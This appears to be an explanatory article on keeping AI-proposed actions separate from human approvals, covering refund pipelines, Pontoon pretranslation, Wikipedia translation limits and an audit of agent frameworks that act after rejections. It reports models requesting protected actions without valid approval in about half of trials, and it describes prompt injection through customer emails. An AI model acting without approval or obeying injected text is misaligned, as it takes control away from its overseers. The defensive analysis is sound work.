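# Keeping AI-proposed actions apart from human-authorised actions in automated pipelines

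## How a suggestion can be carried out without approval

Companies increasingly let language models suggest actions. A model might read a customer's complaint and suggest a refund, or read a bug report and suggest a code change. The suggestion is stored in a table, code repository, conversation or file of notes until a second program, usually a much simpler one, carries it out. People often record their decisions in the same place because it is convenient to keep everything about a refund, for example, in one row. If the second program can't distinguish what someone has approved from what a person or model has only suggested, it may do things that nobody approved. This can happen without a break-in or a crash.

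A *proposal* is an action that a model or a person has suggested but that nobody with the right to decide has yet approved. An *approval* is an authorised person's decision that one stated action may go ahead. A *shared store* holds both, and the *executor* is the program that reads the store and acts. To act in another system, such as a bank's, the executor needs a *credential* (a key, token or password). An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act. It can fill the store with proposals, and in some set-ups it is also the executor.

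### A refund table with four rows

Suppose a shop keeps its refunds in a table. Every night a payment program reads the table and sends money from the shop's bank account. Tonight the table has four rows.

| Row | Who wrote it | What the clerk decided | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clerk | Approved | £40 |
| B | Model | Approved | £60 |
| C | Model | Nothing yet | £300 |
| D | Model | Rejected | £500 |

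The shop's programmer wrote the payment program when only clerks could add rows to the table and every row was a refund to pay. So the program doesn't read the decision column. It pays all four rows, £900 in total, including the £500 that the clerk turned down.

Somebody notices row D and adds a line of code that skips rejected rows. The program now pays £400. None of its payments contradicts a decision anyone has made, but £300 goes to row C, which nobody has looked at. Only a third rule, to pay a row if and only if it carries an approval, gives the correct total of £100 for rows A and B.

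The amount in row B could change from £60 to £600 after the clerk approves it, perhaps because the model runs again on the same complaint and revises its estimate, or because a colleague corrects what looks like a typing error. The decision column would still read "approved", so the third rule would pay £640, although the clerk agreed to only £100.

Even the correct £100 is correct only in the sense that an authorised person approved it; the customer may not be owed the money. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, a $100 expense claim that comes with a false statement of approval. If the rules require signatures from two of three officials, two corrupt officials, though not one alone, can produce a valid proof of approval, which the paying program will accept and no test on the decision column can catch.

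### Five faults

**The executor does not check for approval.** This happened in the £900 case. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models hold back by themselves when the proof of approval is invalid. Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 54.2%. A fixed check inside the tool, built to reject invalid proofs, blocked all of these requests. In about half the trials, therefore, only the check prevented the action.

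The check must also happen where the credential is held. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that the person who approved a change to a code repository used to hold the login token that put it through, so approval and action happened together. With an agent, the agent's process may hold the credential while the person reviews the change on a separate screen, and the agent can then make the change without the person's approval. The third rule gives no protection if the shop's model has the bank key, because the model can pay a refund without using the table.

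**A missing or default value counts as approval.** Row C has an empty decision column, and the £400 rule treats empty as yes. The same thing happens if the database fills in "approved" for every new row, or if the program looks up the approval, gets no answer in time and carries on. *CWE-636*, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this general pattern as "failing open", where a product falls back to a less secure state after an error. One example is a network switch that broadcasts everyone's traffic to everyone when its address table overflows. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to keep things running with little support work.

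The alternative is to *fail closed*, which means refusing the action when the approval is missing, unreadable or doubtful. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, has three possible decisions (allow, deny and wait), and a wait does not permit sending. Row C is a wait. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives every grant of authority an explicit default for actions that the grant does not cover, so that these are not allowed by oversight. Failing closed will delay some refunds. A shop that listens to complaints will then be under steady pressure to fail open, because customers whose refunds are late will complain, whereas a customer who received £300 too much may well keep quiet.

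**The model's process can write the approval field.** If the model adds rows through the same database account as the clerks' screen, it can fill in the decision column as well as the amount. This can happen without any attempt to get around the approval step. A model that has seen a thousand finished rows may produce another that looks finished, with "approved" in it, or it may copy the word from an email in which a customer claims that the shop has already agreed. If row C is marked as approved in this way, the executor's check works as designed and £400 is paid under the third rule, even though no person approved the payment.

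Qin and colleagues deal with this by recording who issued each grant of authority and treating the grant as invalid if the issuer's name came from a web page or a tool's output. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) sets a rule for the whole system, under which an agent may propose an action but only a separate, authoritative service may carry it out. In the shop, the clerks' approvals would need to reach the table by a path that the model's process cannot use.

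**The action changes after approval.** Row B is the example. MITRE's *CWE-367* lists this weakness as "time-of-check time-of-use": a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it relying on the old check. The gap lasts a fraction of a second in textbook cases, but it lasts all afternoon when a clerk approves a payment for a nightly run.

A log entry is not enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a line reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. Their design stores an *approval record* of who approved which exact action, when and under which rules. The record includes a hash of the approved item, a short fingerprint computed from the content that changes if the content does. Any later change therefore makes the approval invalid, a property called *binding*. In the refund example, the clerk's approval would be bound to £60, so the system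 would refuse to pay the £600 in row B. *HGC* also rechecks the authority and the approval immediately before sending, and sends each admitted request at most once, so that an approved £60 refund isn't paid again the next night.

Circumstances can also change while the row stays the same. If the customer's card company has reversed the charge since the clerk approved the £60, the shop no longer owes it. *Authority at Commit Time* therefore requires each proposal to declare the facts it depends on, and the service refuses the proposal if any of them has changed. It ignores unrelated changes, because reviewers tire of having to approve again after every small change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that too many requests for reauthorisation lead people to grant broad, remembered approvals, which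 brings back the problem of stale approvals.

**The label disappears when a person or model copies or summarises the item.** A clerk might export the table to a spreadsheet and keep only the customer and amount columns, or a model might write in a weekly note that there are four refunds on file, totalling £900. Both are accurate, but both omit the decision column. A program that later works from the note cannot determine that two of the refunds lack approval. This happens routinely with *agent memory*, the notes that a model writes from past interactions and that later runs read in place of the full history.

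Surapani and colleagues describe the same loss in chains of agents. The first agent summarises the user's task, the next receives part of the summary, and the last calls a tool with a valid credential that does not record what the user permitted. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers a sensible rule for such copies: a system may quote or summarise untrusted text, and the copy keeps the record of where the text came from but gains no new authority. Under that rule, the weekly note can remind someone to look at the refunds, but the executor has to go back to the approval record to pay one. Repairing the table does not by itself help, because the note may be in a different system.

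### Who wrote it and who allowed it

*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced an item, and from which sources. *Authority* is the right to have an action carried out. Both machine-written and human-written rows occur with and without authority, so telling them apart is not enough to identify which actions are authorised.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | Row A: pay | A refund that a trainee typed in and nobody has approved: don't pay |
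| **A model wrote it** | Row B at £60: pay | Rows C and D: don't pay |

Suppose the shop decides by the columns alone, paying whatever a person wrote and blocking whatever a model wrote. It then pays the trainee's refund, which it shouldn't, and withholds the £60 that the clerk approved. Of the four refunds in the original table, it pays only the first, for £40. An "AI-generated" label has many uses, but the executor can't use it to decide what to do with row B.

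*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file with a particular number. The same words can be legitimate clean-up in one case and destroy someone's data in another, depending on who gave the instruction and what task the user had set. On this account, security is a relation between an action and its context, so it cannot be judged from the action alone.

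Provenance is still useful. Surapani and colleagues keep one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can flow, and they want the system to check both when it acts. A shop could reasonably use provenance to require a second signature on model-written refunds above some amount. Qin and colleagues let a doubtful source trigger closer inspection, but they don't let a reputable source make an uncovered action allowed, because "evidence is not authority". For example, an email address may appear in a trustworthy document without anyone having agreed to send mail there.

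### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave one version of the shop's mistake its name. The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and let it write, and the billing information was lost.

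Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its licence's authority for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy also notes that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers later added the licence. Similarly, the shop's payment program became wrong when the model got permission to add rows, although nobody had changed the program.

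Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file has no such capability to give.

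As in the story, the executor that reads the refund table is a deputy. It carries the shop's credential and takes its instructions from rows that several authors wrote. When it pays row C, it uses the shop's authority on behalf of an author that had none. The bank can't catch this because the request arrives with a valid key.

That explanation doesn't cover row B at £600, because the clerk did approve row B and there is no confusion about whose authority is being used. If the clerk gave the executor a capability to pay row B, the executor would pay whatever amount row B contained that night. A capability specifies which object a program may act on, but the shop also needs to specify what that object contains.

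Hardy's compiler was an ordinary program, so an engineer could in principle fix it. A language model, however, is an "inherently confusable deputy", David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It processes both instructions and data as text to continue, so engineers can reduce the risk that it will obey a sentence in a customer's email but probably never eliminate it. The post recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. This gives the shop a strong reason to keep the executor a plain program. A model that reads the table and decides what to pay may follow the word "rejected" nearly every time, but one failure could pay out the £500 in row D.

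### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. Military rules of the time mostly protected secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing anyone from falsifying the accounts. Computer-security bodies held a three-day workshop in response to the paper that October, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

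The Clark-Wilson model divides data into *constrained* items, whose correctness the business depends on, such as account balances, and *unconstrained* items, which are everything else, including anything typed at a keyboard. Only certain procedures may change constrained items, and a responsible person must first certify that each procedure keeps them valid. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either turn every possible input into a valid constrained item or reject it. The system also enforces a list of permissions. *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives these as triples of a user, a procedure, and the set of constrained items on which that user may run it. The model also divides duties between people so that nobody can push a false transaction through alone.

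Under this model, everything the shop's language model writes is unconstrained data, the list of refunds to pay is constrained data, and the clerk's approval screen is the certified procedure for moving rows from one to the other. Row C never reaches the payment program because nobody has taken it through the screen. The language model can't approve its own rows because no triple allows it to run the approval procedure. An editing tool that raises row B to £600 but leaves its approval in place should fail certification.

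Row A breaks the division of duties most plainly, because one clerk both entered and approved it, a route to petty fraud that existed long before language models. Row B has a model as author and a clerk as approver, but one person is still on both sides if the clerk asked the model for the refund. Clark and Wilson had only people in mind and do not address this case. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names the Clark-Wilson model as an ancestor, requires at least two sources that are independent by construction, meaning separate authenticated channels or separately administered systems, before a stored item may gain authority. A clerk and the clerk's own assistant would presumably not count as independent sources.

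The model leaves out most of the hard work. The policy is quite abstract, according to the University of Texas at Austin slides, and someone has to fill in the actual data and procedures. It requires an approval procedure but doesn't specify whether the approval should cover the amount, the recipient or the reason. Certification also means establishing that a procedure behaves properly on every possible input. That is feasible for a short payment program, but nobody can currently do it for a language model, so the language model has to stay on the unconstrained side. The clerk can also follow every rule while approving two hundred refunds in a morning without reading any of them.

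## Translation platforms that store machine drafts beside human translations

Translation platforms have kept approved and unapproved text in one database for years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a platform called Pontoon, where contributors, mostly volunteers, translate *strings*, the short pieces of text on menus, buttons and messages. Mozilla (2026) counted 551,378 submitted translations and 472,195 approved ones in 2025. The executor is a *sync* that runs about every ten minutes and writes translations from Pontoon's database into the repositories that hold the products' files.

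### What Pontoon exports

Mozilla's guide for translators describes four states that a translation can have.

| State | Who or what puts a translation there | Does the sync export it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested | Any contributor | No |
| Approved | A translator or team manager for that language | Yes |
| Rejected | A translator or team manager | No |
| Pretranslated | Pontoon, automatically | Yes, unless it fails a quality check |

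Unlike the shop's payment program, the sync reads the state before it acts, but it doesn't limit itself to approved text. A newcomer's suggestion stays in the database until a translator accepts it, while a machine draft that nobody has read goes straight into the product's files. Pretranslation is off by default, and a language's translators or managers have to request it from Mozilla's staff. Once enabled, it gives machine drafts standing permission to ship without anyone approving them individually.

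Pontoon's first design separated what people and machines could write. In *Save pre-translations as "Fuzzy.Next"*, the Pontoon developer mathjazz proposed that people could submit only unreviewed or translated entries, and machines only entries in a new state between the two, so a machine could not mark its own draft as approved. The first implementation reused an existing state, "fuzzy". In *Make distinction between Pretranslated and Fuzzy strings*, mathjazz pointed out that the older gettext file format already used that word for translations that products ignore. "Fuzzy" therefore marked translations to ship in some files and translations to leave out in others. Pontoon now has a separate pretranslated state.

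Approval in Pontoon does not guarantee careful review. A translator can save a translation directly, with no second reader, or select a long list of strings and approve the latest suggestion for each with one button. Translators can also take text from the machine suggestions beside the editing box and save it as an approved translation.

### One string from draft to release

Mozilla's *A Deep Dive Into the Evolution of Pretranslation in Pontoon* (2024) gives the example of a label that combines two file sizes, as in "3 MB of 10 MB". The English string is `{ $partialSize } of { $totalSize }`, and the program fills in the two variables. Suppose a developer adds this string to Firefox and the Slovenian team uses pretranslation.

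After the sync imports the string, Pontoon looks for an exact match in its *translation memory*, the list of earlier approved translations. If it finds none, it sends the string to Google's AutoML Translation, which uses a model trained on the Slovenian team's past work. In Mozilla's example, the draft came back with a space after each dollar sign, which breaks the variables. When Pontoon's checks find such an error, Pontoon requests a second draft using a glossary that lists each variable as its own translation. If the second draft passes the checks, Pontoon marks it as pretranslated and the next sync exports it. Otherwise, Pontoon keeps it out of the repository until somebody fixes it.

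Pretranslation normally produces a first translation in under 30 minutes, according to Mozilla's *Pretranslation*. Firefox Nightly, the test version, updates twice a day, so testers may see a machine-translated Slovenian label before any speaker of the language has checked it. Reviewers can find the draft in Pontoon, Mozilla's translation platform, by filtering for pretranslated strings. Approving the draft changes its state in Pontoon but not its text. Rejecting it removes the text from the repository, and saving a better version rejects the draft automatically. If no one reviews the draft before the next release, it goes out to all users.

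The checks mostly concern form. A draft that says "keep" where the English says "delete" could have perfect punctuation and intact variables.

Before offering the feature widely, Mozilla measured how often reviewers accepted such drafts. Mozilla's *Pretranslation in Pontoon* (2023) reports that in a first trial, reviewers approved 65.10% of 1,318 Italian and Slovenian strings without changes. In a second trial, from April to June 2023, reviewers in nine languages went through 3,211 strings. The average approval rate was 61.10%, ranging from 41.85% for Traditional Chinese to 84.29% for German.

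A rejected draft may need only a small correction. Reviewers rejected 963 strings in the second trial, but translators who graded these judged 80.89% of them usable. The other 184 or so, about 5.7% of all strings reviewed, were unusable, which in Mozilla's grading means that readers couldn't understand them or would be misled. In the first trial, 5.4% of the strings reviewed were unusable.

Both trials mixed Google's drafts with exact matches from translation memory. In its 2024 account, Mozilla reports that reviewers approved about 50% of Google's drafts unchanged and 90% of the memory matches. These figures are a few years old, and a newer engine might well do better.

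### When the label leaves the database

The pretranslated mark is useful only to programs that receive it. In *Advice For Best Practice*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, a user who ran a separate copy of Pontoon reported importing existing translations and marking them as unreviewed, but the next sync with the repository changed them all back to approved. Presumably the files held the text without the new review state, and Pontoon treated any text it found there as approved.

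XLIFF, a file format for moving text between translation tools, is maintained by the standards body OASIS. In *XLIFF Version 1.2*, each string can have an `approved` field set to yes or no. A `state` field gives the stage of work, such as "needs-translation" or "final", and a `state-qualifier` field can record that the text came from machine translation. Version 2 dropped `approved` and relies on `state`, which runs from "initial" through "translated" and "reviewed" to "final".

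OASIS's *XLIFF Version 2.2. Part 1* (2025) includes an optional module for suggestions, Translation Candidates, so a machine draft can stay out of the field that holds the actual translation. Tools must preserve standard XLIFF fields they can't handle, but are only advised to preserve custom ones. A company's own "approved by" field therefore has a weaker guarantee of being preserved.

Tools don't always follow the rule. In *"Approved" attribute is not supported?*, a GitHub discussion, JSebastianN complained that NAB Tools removed `approved` from every string. Another participant had never heard of the attribute. Pomykała, in *XLIFF*, said that the SimpleLocalize platform skipped `state` on import because few systems seemed to use it. The platform has since marked as complete the request that it read `state`.

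The effect of a missing field depends on how the receiving program treats it. Weblate's *XLIFF 1.1 and 1.2* describes different defaults for two fields. If `approved` is missing, Weblate imports the string as waiting for review. This default fails closed, but somebody has to review the string again. If `state` is missing, Weblate counts the string as translated as soon as it contains any target text. If a tool dropped that field from a machine draft marked "needs-translation", Weblate would treat the draft as translated, though not approved, and a product that ships all translated strings would include it.

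The opposite error is to hold back good work. The desktop program OmegaT used to leave `state` at "needs-translation" after a person had finished a string, so the Crowdin platform refused the result, according to a request in OmegaT's *XLIFF* (2020). OmegaT's developers fixed this in version 5.4. People are likely to complain about this error sooner than about one in Weblate's direction, as with the shop's late refunds.

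A program can also pass on a translation's status and then ignore it. WordPress.org keeps separate translations for the stable and development versions of the same plugin, and its sync used to copy only approved translations between them. *Changeset 12400* (spiraltee, 2023) extended the copying to rejected and fuzzy translations. timse201 then reported, in *Rejecting fuzzy strings can apporve translations*, that rejecting a fuzzy string in the stable version approved it in the development version, and another developer reproduced the fault. The old code marked the matching translation as approved whatever status it received. This was correct when the sync copied only approved translations, much as Hardy's compiler was correct until the engineers gave it a second authority.

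### Measuring how much an editor changed

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool gives an editor a machine-translated draft of an article from another language. The editor revises and publishes it without a separate reviewer's approval. To discourage people from publishing the raw draft, the tool compares the finished text with the machine's version and calculates the share that the editor left unchanged.

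Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has set out these default limits in a design proposal:

| Unedited machine text | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Up to 85% | Publishes the article |
| Over 85%, up to 95% | Warns the editor, then publishes the article with a tag asking the community to review it |
| Over 95% | Refuses to publish |

An editor who has had a translation deleted in the past 30 days can't publish one that leaves more than 85% of the machine draft unchanged. A related proposal from Wikimedia would lower the older general limit from 99% to 95%, which the mobile version already used. Individual Wikipedias can set stricter limits, and the proposal lists 80% for Armenian, 70% for Indonesian and 45% for Kurdish, so an editor on the Kurdish Wikipedia has to change more than half of the draft, however good it is.

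The design also lets editors mark a paragraph as reviewed, which lowers its unedited share by five percentage points, for example from 90% to 85%. It therefore treats the review as a small edit, although saying that a paragraph is fine is much closer to approving it than changing any number of its words.

### Whether an edit shows approval

Reviewers can approve a correct draft without editing it. In Mozilla's second trial, they approved an average of 61.10% of the machine drafts unchanged. If a platform counted strings as reviewed only when someone had edited them, it would treat all of these as unreviewed.

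A Serbian translator, Djido, ran into this restriction in April 2025 and objected in Wikimedia's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated* that the tool required superficial changes to text that was already good enough. One developer replied that the tool has no information about the machine translation's quality, and another acknowledged that the restriction seems counterintuitive as machine translation improves. But Djido had also said that most of the text came straight from the machine, with only the most noticeable errors corrected and the rest left until after publication. A second Serbian speaker found mistakes in the article, so blocking it was justified, even though the stated reason was poor.

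Editing a draft, on the other hand, doesn't require reading it. While testing an earlier version of the limits, a Wikimedia developer pasted in enough lorem ipsum filler text to bring the unedited share below the limit. A separate rule against ten unmodified paragraphs still blocked the article, but the simplified design above drops that rule. An editor could also get below the limit by swapping synonyms throughout a draft without looking at the original.

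The measure works better for a long article than for a single string. Suppose each paragraph of a draft independently has a 61% chance of needing no change. The chance that a twenty-paragraph article needs no changes is then about one in 20,000, so if an article is left untouched, very probably nobody read it. If the machine improves until 95% of paragraphs need no change, that chance rises to more than one in three, and an untouched article is only weak evidence that nobody read it. The limits become less informative as the drafts improve, and changing the percentage doesn't solve that.

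The measurement also has smaller problems. Wikimedia notes that names, templates and references are often rightly left unchanged, and lists word order and languages without spaces among the things its calculation needs to handle better.

According to *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*, Wikipedia's editors delete about 3% of articles made with Content Translation and about 12% of others. The limits may explain some of the difference, but a translated article also covers a subject that already has an article in another language, so it is less likely to be about something too obscure for Wikipedia. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

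Wikipedia's editors have also tried holding people responsible for what they publish. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes their rules for translators paid by an organisation called OKA. A translator with four warnings in six months for content that fails verification is blocked at the next example. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. This exception requires a decision about the text by an identifiable person, while the share of changed words can only suggest that someone made one. The discussion of agent-written pull requests returns to Wikimedia's translation records, using them in a replay of rules that let some drafts bypass review.

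### When to ship unreviewed text under a label

Mozilla argues for exporting machine drafts on the grounds that an imperfect translation is often better than none. Without the draft, a Slovenian user who can't read English is left with an English menu. A clumsy menu label usually does little harm, and a reviewer can replace it in the next update. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to ship first and review afterwards, provided that somebody does review.

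Mozilla's guidelines restrict which languages and projects can use pretranslation, the Pontoon feature that supplies machine drafts for human review. A language needs an active manager, and a new project should normally have fewer than 400 untranslated strings, so that reviewers aren't swamped. Reviews in the language's existing projects should take less than three weeks on average. Mozilla chose that figure because most of its products ship every four weeks, according to its forum announcement, *Pretranslation in Pontoon*. Staff consider switching the feature off if reviewers approve fewer than 40% of drafts unchanged or take longer than six weeks.

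The six-week guideline is too long if the aim is to review text before release. A language that averages five weeks meets it, yet many of its drafts reach the public before anyone reviews them. In the second trial, reviews took about 8 days on average, or 2.5 days excluding the slowest language. If these are simple averages over the nine languages, the slowest took around 50 days.

The label doesn't reduce this risk for the person using the product. It helps reviewers find the drafts in Pontoon's lists and filters, but a Firefox user presumably sees an ordinary menu. At the trial's error rate, a new project with 400 strings would ship with about 23 unusable translations if nobody reviewed the drafts in time. Most might only confuse users, but one could be on the button that confirms deleting saved passwords. That string ought to wait for a translator. However, administrators turn the feature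 on by project and language, according to Mozilla's *Managing Pretranslation*, so the button is treated like the rest of the menu.

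## Published approval workflows that act after a rejection

Pontoon exports unreviewed drafts because Mozilla and its translators chose to allow it. Other systems ask a person for approval, record the rejection, and carry out the action anyway. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for this failure in published workflows, in the software that runs agents, and in language models. Their November 2026 audit also tested for the opposite failure, in which an approved action never happens.

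### Two obligations

*Refusal safety* means once a person has decided, no action that the decision denies may take effect, even briefly. A shop that pays a rejected refund and takes the money back an hour later still breaks this rule. *Bounded authorization completeness* means the system must finish every approved action within a set number of steps, as long as the action is still possible, its conditions still hold and nobody has withdrawn the approval.

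To meet both obligations, a system must track outstanding work. Deng and colleagues define this as *P* = *A* \ *done*, the actions that the latest decision authorises (*A*) minus those already done. If a clerk approves refunds of £40 and £60 and the program pays the £40, the £60 is still outstanding. If the clerk then withdraws approval for the £60, nothing is outstanding and the program should pay nothing more.

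A test of only one obligation would give a perfect score to a useless program. The audit ran two such programs as baselines, on 100 cases each. The one that never acted prevented all 100 denied actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. The one that always acted completed every approved action but also carried out every denied one.

Whether failing to carry out an approved action is the safer error depends on the action. In a hypothetical example from Deng and colleagues, an officer approves cancelling two military strikes, but the planning agent cancels only one and then asks for approval again while the other remains active. The audit counts such repeated requests as unfinished work, although asking again is sometimes right, for instance if the price has changed since the person agreed.

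### Running each case twice

For each case, the auditors kept everything before the decision the same, including the customer, the order and the proposed action. They ran the case once with Approve and once with Reject, and checked each time whether the action took effect. They relied on the test system's own records or the requests it sent out, and did not accept a model's claim to have stopped as evidence. Each pair of runs has four possible results.

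| After Approve | After Reject | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action happens | Nothing happens | The decision controls the action |
| Action happens | Action happens | The decision makes no difference |
| Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The system loses approved work, or is simply broken |
| Nothing happens | Action happens | Someone has swapped the two branches |

A tester needs the Approve run even when checking only rejections. A workflow with the wrong password for the shop's bank would pay nothing after either Reject or Approve, so the Reject run alone would be weak evidence that the approval step works.

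Deng and colleagues applied this test to n8n, a tool for building automations by linking steps in a diagram. Users publish their workflows for others to copy. In an archive of 5,606 public workflows, 267 had a built-in step that waits, and 221 of those also had AI-related steps. The auditors picked 100 workflows from the archive, looking for approval paths they could interpret.

| Stage | Workflows left |
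|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Both runs reached an end | 67 |
| Approve led to the protected action | 65 |
| The two runs were a fair comparison | 59 |

The study used n8n itself to run the part of each workflow that follows the decision, and intercepted its requests to outside services so that none reached them. After a rejection, four of the 59 workflows still carried out the protected action (6.8%, 95% interval 2.7 to 16.2%), and the other 55 held it back.

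The interval covers only the uncertainty from a small sample. It doesn't correct for how the auditors chose the workflows, and they say their figures do not estimate how common the faults are in use. Workflows too tangled to interpret might well contain more mistakes, and the 41 that dropped out could have any failure rate. People edit published workflows, so a company may have removed the fault before using its copy, or added another. Because the test intercepts requests, it can show that a workflow sends a request to publish a post, for example, but not whether the real service would have accepted it.

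Even so, four working examples are enough to show that this mistake gets into workflows that people offer to others as models.

### Why an approval step is not enough

Three of the four workflows pause for a person's decision, then go on to the next step without checking what it was. One sends a reply to a customer, one queues a video for production and one publishes a social media post. The shop's first payment program had the same fault.

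This mistake is easy to make because of how approval steps commonly work. Elastic's *Wait for approval* explains that in its workflow product, an approval step finishes successfully after either answer. Declining doesn't fail the step or cancel the workflow, so the builder has to add a branch that checks the decision. In *Human in the loop approval not working as expected* (2026), a thread on the forum of the automation company Zapier, Tanvi Sachar gave the same explanation to a user whose later steps ran after a denial. The suggested fix was a filter on the decision, but a user replied that filters hadn't solved the problem.

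"Success" in these products therefore means that somebody answered. This convention is useful because a rejection often needs follow-up steps of its own, such as telling the author what to change, but it relies on the builder to make the workflow safe. A product could instead stop after a rejection unless the builder had added a rejection branch, so that a workflow without one would fail closed.

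The fourth workflow does test the decision and enters its rejection branch after Reject, but that branch writes `Status=Approved`. Perhaps somebody copied the approval branch and forgot to change the value. When Deng and colleagues replaced "Approved" with "Pending", the workflow passed. This mistake could spread further than the other three because the false status goes into a stored record. A second program that acts only on approved records would read that status and proceed.

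All four workflows have an approval step before the protected action, so an auditor who checks only for that step will pass them all. Requiring a branch after the approval step would catch the three workflows that ignore the answer, but not the fourth, which has the branch but has one wrong word in a field. The audit's toolkit checks for both untested decisions and approval words on rejection paths, but it would presumably miss a workflow that records approval as the number 1. Running the workflow with Reject and checking what happens catches the fault however the builder made it.

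This test is simple to run. UiPath's *Add human approval to a workflow* tells builders of automations to test both the Approve and Reject branches before publishing, either by completing a real task or by simulating the answer. In n8n, a template by Sarvia for AI-drafted customer replies correctly separates the two outcomes, with a step that reads the decision, sends approved replies onward and flags declined ones. The shop could put two copies of the same £300 refund through its system, approve one and reject the other, and check whether only the approved refund left its bank account.

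A person might also give no answer, or one that is hard to classify. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows*, the manual for a popular library for building agents, illustrates both. A developer can set a default outcome for when someone presses Enter without typing anything. The manual recommends "needs revision" as a safe default, but one of its own examples uses "approved", so anyone who copies it gets a system that treats an empty answer as approval and publishes the text.

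CrewAI can also let people reply in their own words and have a language model sort each reply into one of the allowed outcomes. According to the manual, this makes routing reliable because the model has to return an outcome from the list. The model can still choose the wrong one, however. It might classify "fine, but don't send it before Monday" as "approved", even though the reviewer has not approved sending it today. Testers should therefore try a blank reply and a few that are hard to classify, as well as a plain yes and no.

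### Approved actions that never happened

CrewAI is an *agent framework*, a software library that passes a model's requests to tools, pauses when a person has to decide, and resumes afterwards. Deng and colleagues kept the proposed actions, the decisions and the starting data the same so that they could tell faults in the frameworks from faults in the models. The actions were mostly changes to customers' orders in a simulated online shop.

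CrewAI lets a developer split work into parallel branches that meet at a *join*, a step that waits for all of them to finish. One branch might look up a customer's bank details while another waits for a clerk to approve the refund, and the payment step would need both. CrewAI can save the state of the process while it waits, so the developer's program can reload it when the clerk answers, perhaps days later.

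CrewAI 1.15.37 recorded the approval but did not schedule the approved step again if the pause had occurred at a parallel join or at a *router*, a step that chooses which branch comes next. It did not run 336 of 672 approved actions. It correctly withheld all 672 rejected actions, so a tester who tried only Reject would have missed the bug.

The saved data were intact, including the finished branch's result, but CrewAI had lost the information that the join was unfinished. The auditors fixed how a copy of the code tracked this and how it handled the remaining branches and routers. The repaired copy completed all 672 approved actions.

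The 672 runs repeated 37 distinct actions for 20 customers under different arrangements of pauses and branches. Exactly half failed, which suggests that the fault occurs every time in some arrangements and never in others. The 50% rate therefore doesn't predict how often a given CrewAI user will encounter the fault. A company whose processes have no joins or routers would probably not encounter it, while another might lose every approval at one particular step.

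CrewAI may not have fixed the scheduling fault yet. The entries up to 24 November in Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) mention neither the fault nor the audit. A change listed on 12 November preserves the results of earlier steps when a process resumes after human feedback, but it probably addresses a different problem, because the earlier results were still available in the audit's failed runs.

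Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals in a narrower situation. In each of three test cases, a model proposed two order cancellations and the person approved both. ADK 2.14.0 carried out both when the person approved them one after the other or in separate replies to parallel requests, but only one when a single reply contained both approvals. This happened in all three cases with each of the three models the auditors used.

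ADK had received both approvals. According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a reply sent from another program should carry the identifier of the request it answers, so the framework can tell two approvals apart. The framework has to keep each approval separate through to the action, and a general record that the person said yes isn't enough. Google labels the confirmation feature experimental. The known limitations it lists include two session-storage services that don't work with the feature, but not the lost approval. Google has since released version 2.15.1, and it is unclear whether that version has the fault.

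A workflow can pause for approval without such losses. The auditors replayed saved proposals through two other frameworks, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, and the valid test runs completed the approved work. A fourth framework, Mastra, passed a smaller trial with deletions, emails and payments.

### Approvals that should have lapsed

The auditors found that Agno, another agent framework, acted on approvals after their conditions no longer held. They tested version 3.1.12 with simulated banking tools. In one test, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then left too little money to meet that condition. Agno still made the transfer in all four runs in which the person had approved it and the balance had changed, with each of the three models.

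In a second test, the person approved a transfer, then sent a message that withdrew it and approved a different one. Agno carried out the withdrawn transfer in all four such runs, again with every model. The replacement transfer was missing in two runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and eight with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but in none with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The auditors had to adapt the procedure for the DeepSeek and Claude models, which may partly explain the differences between models.

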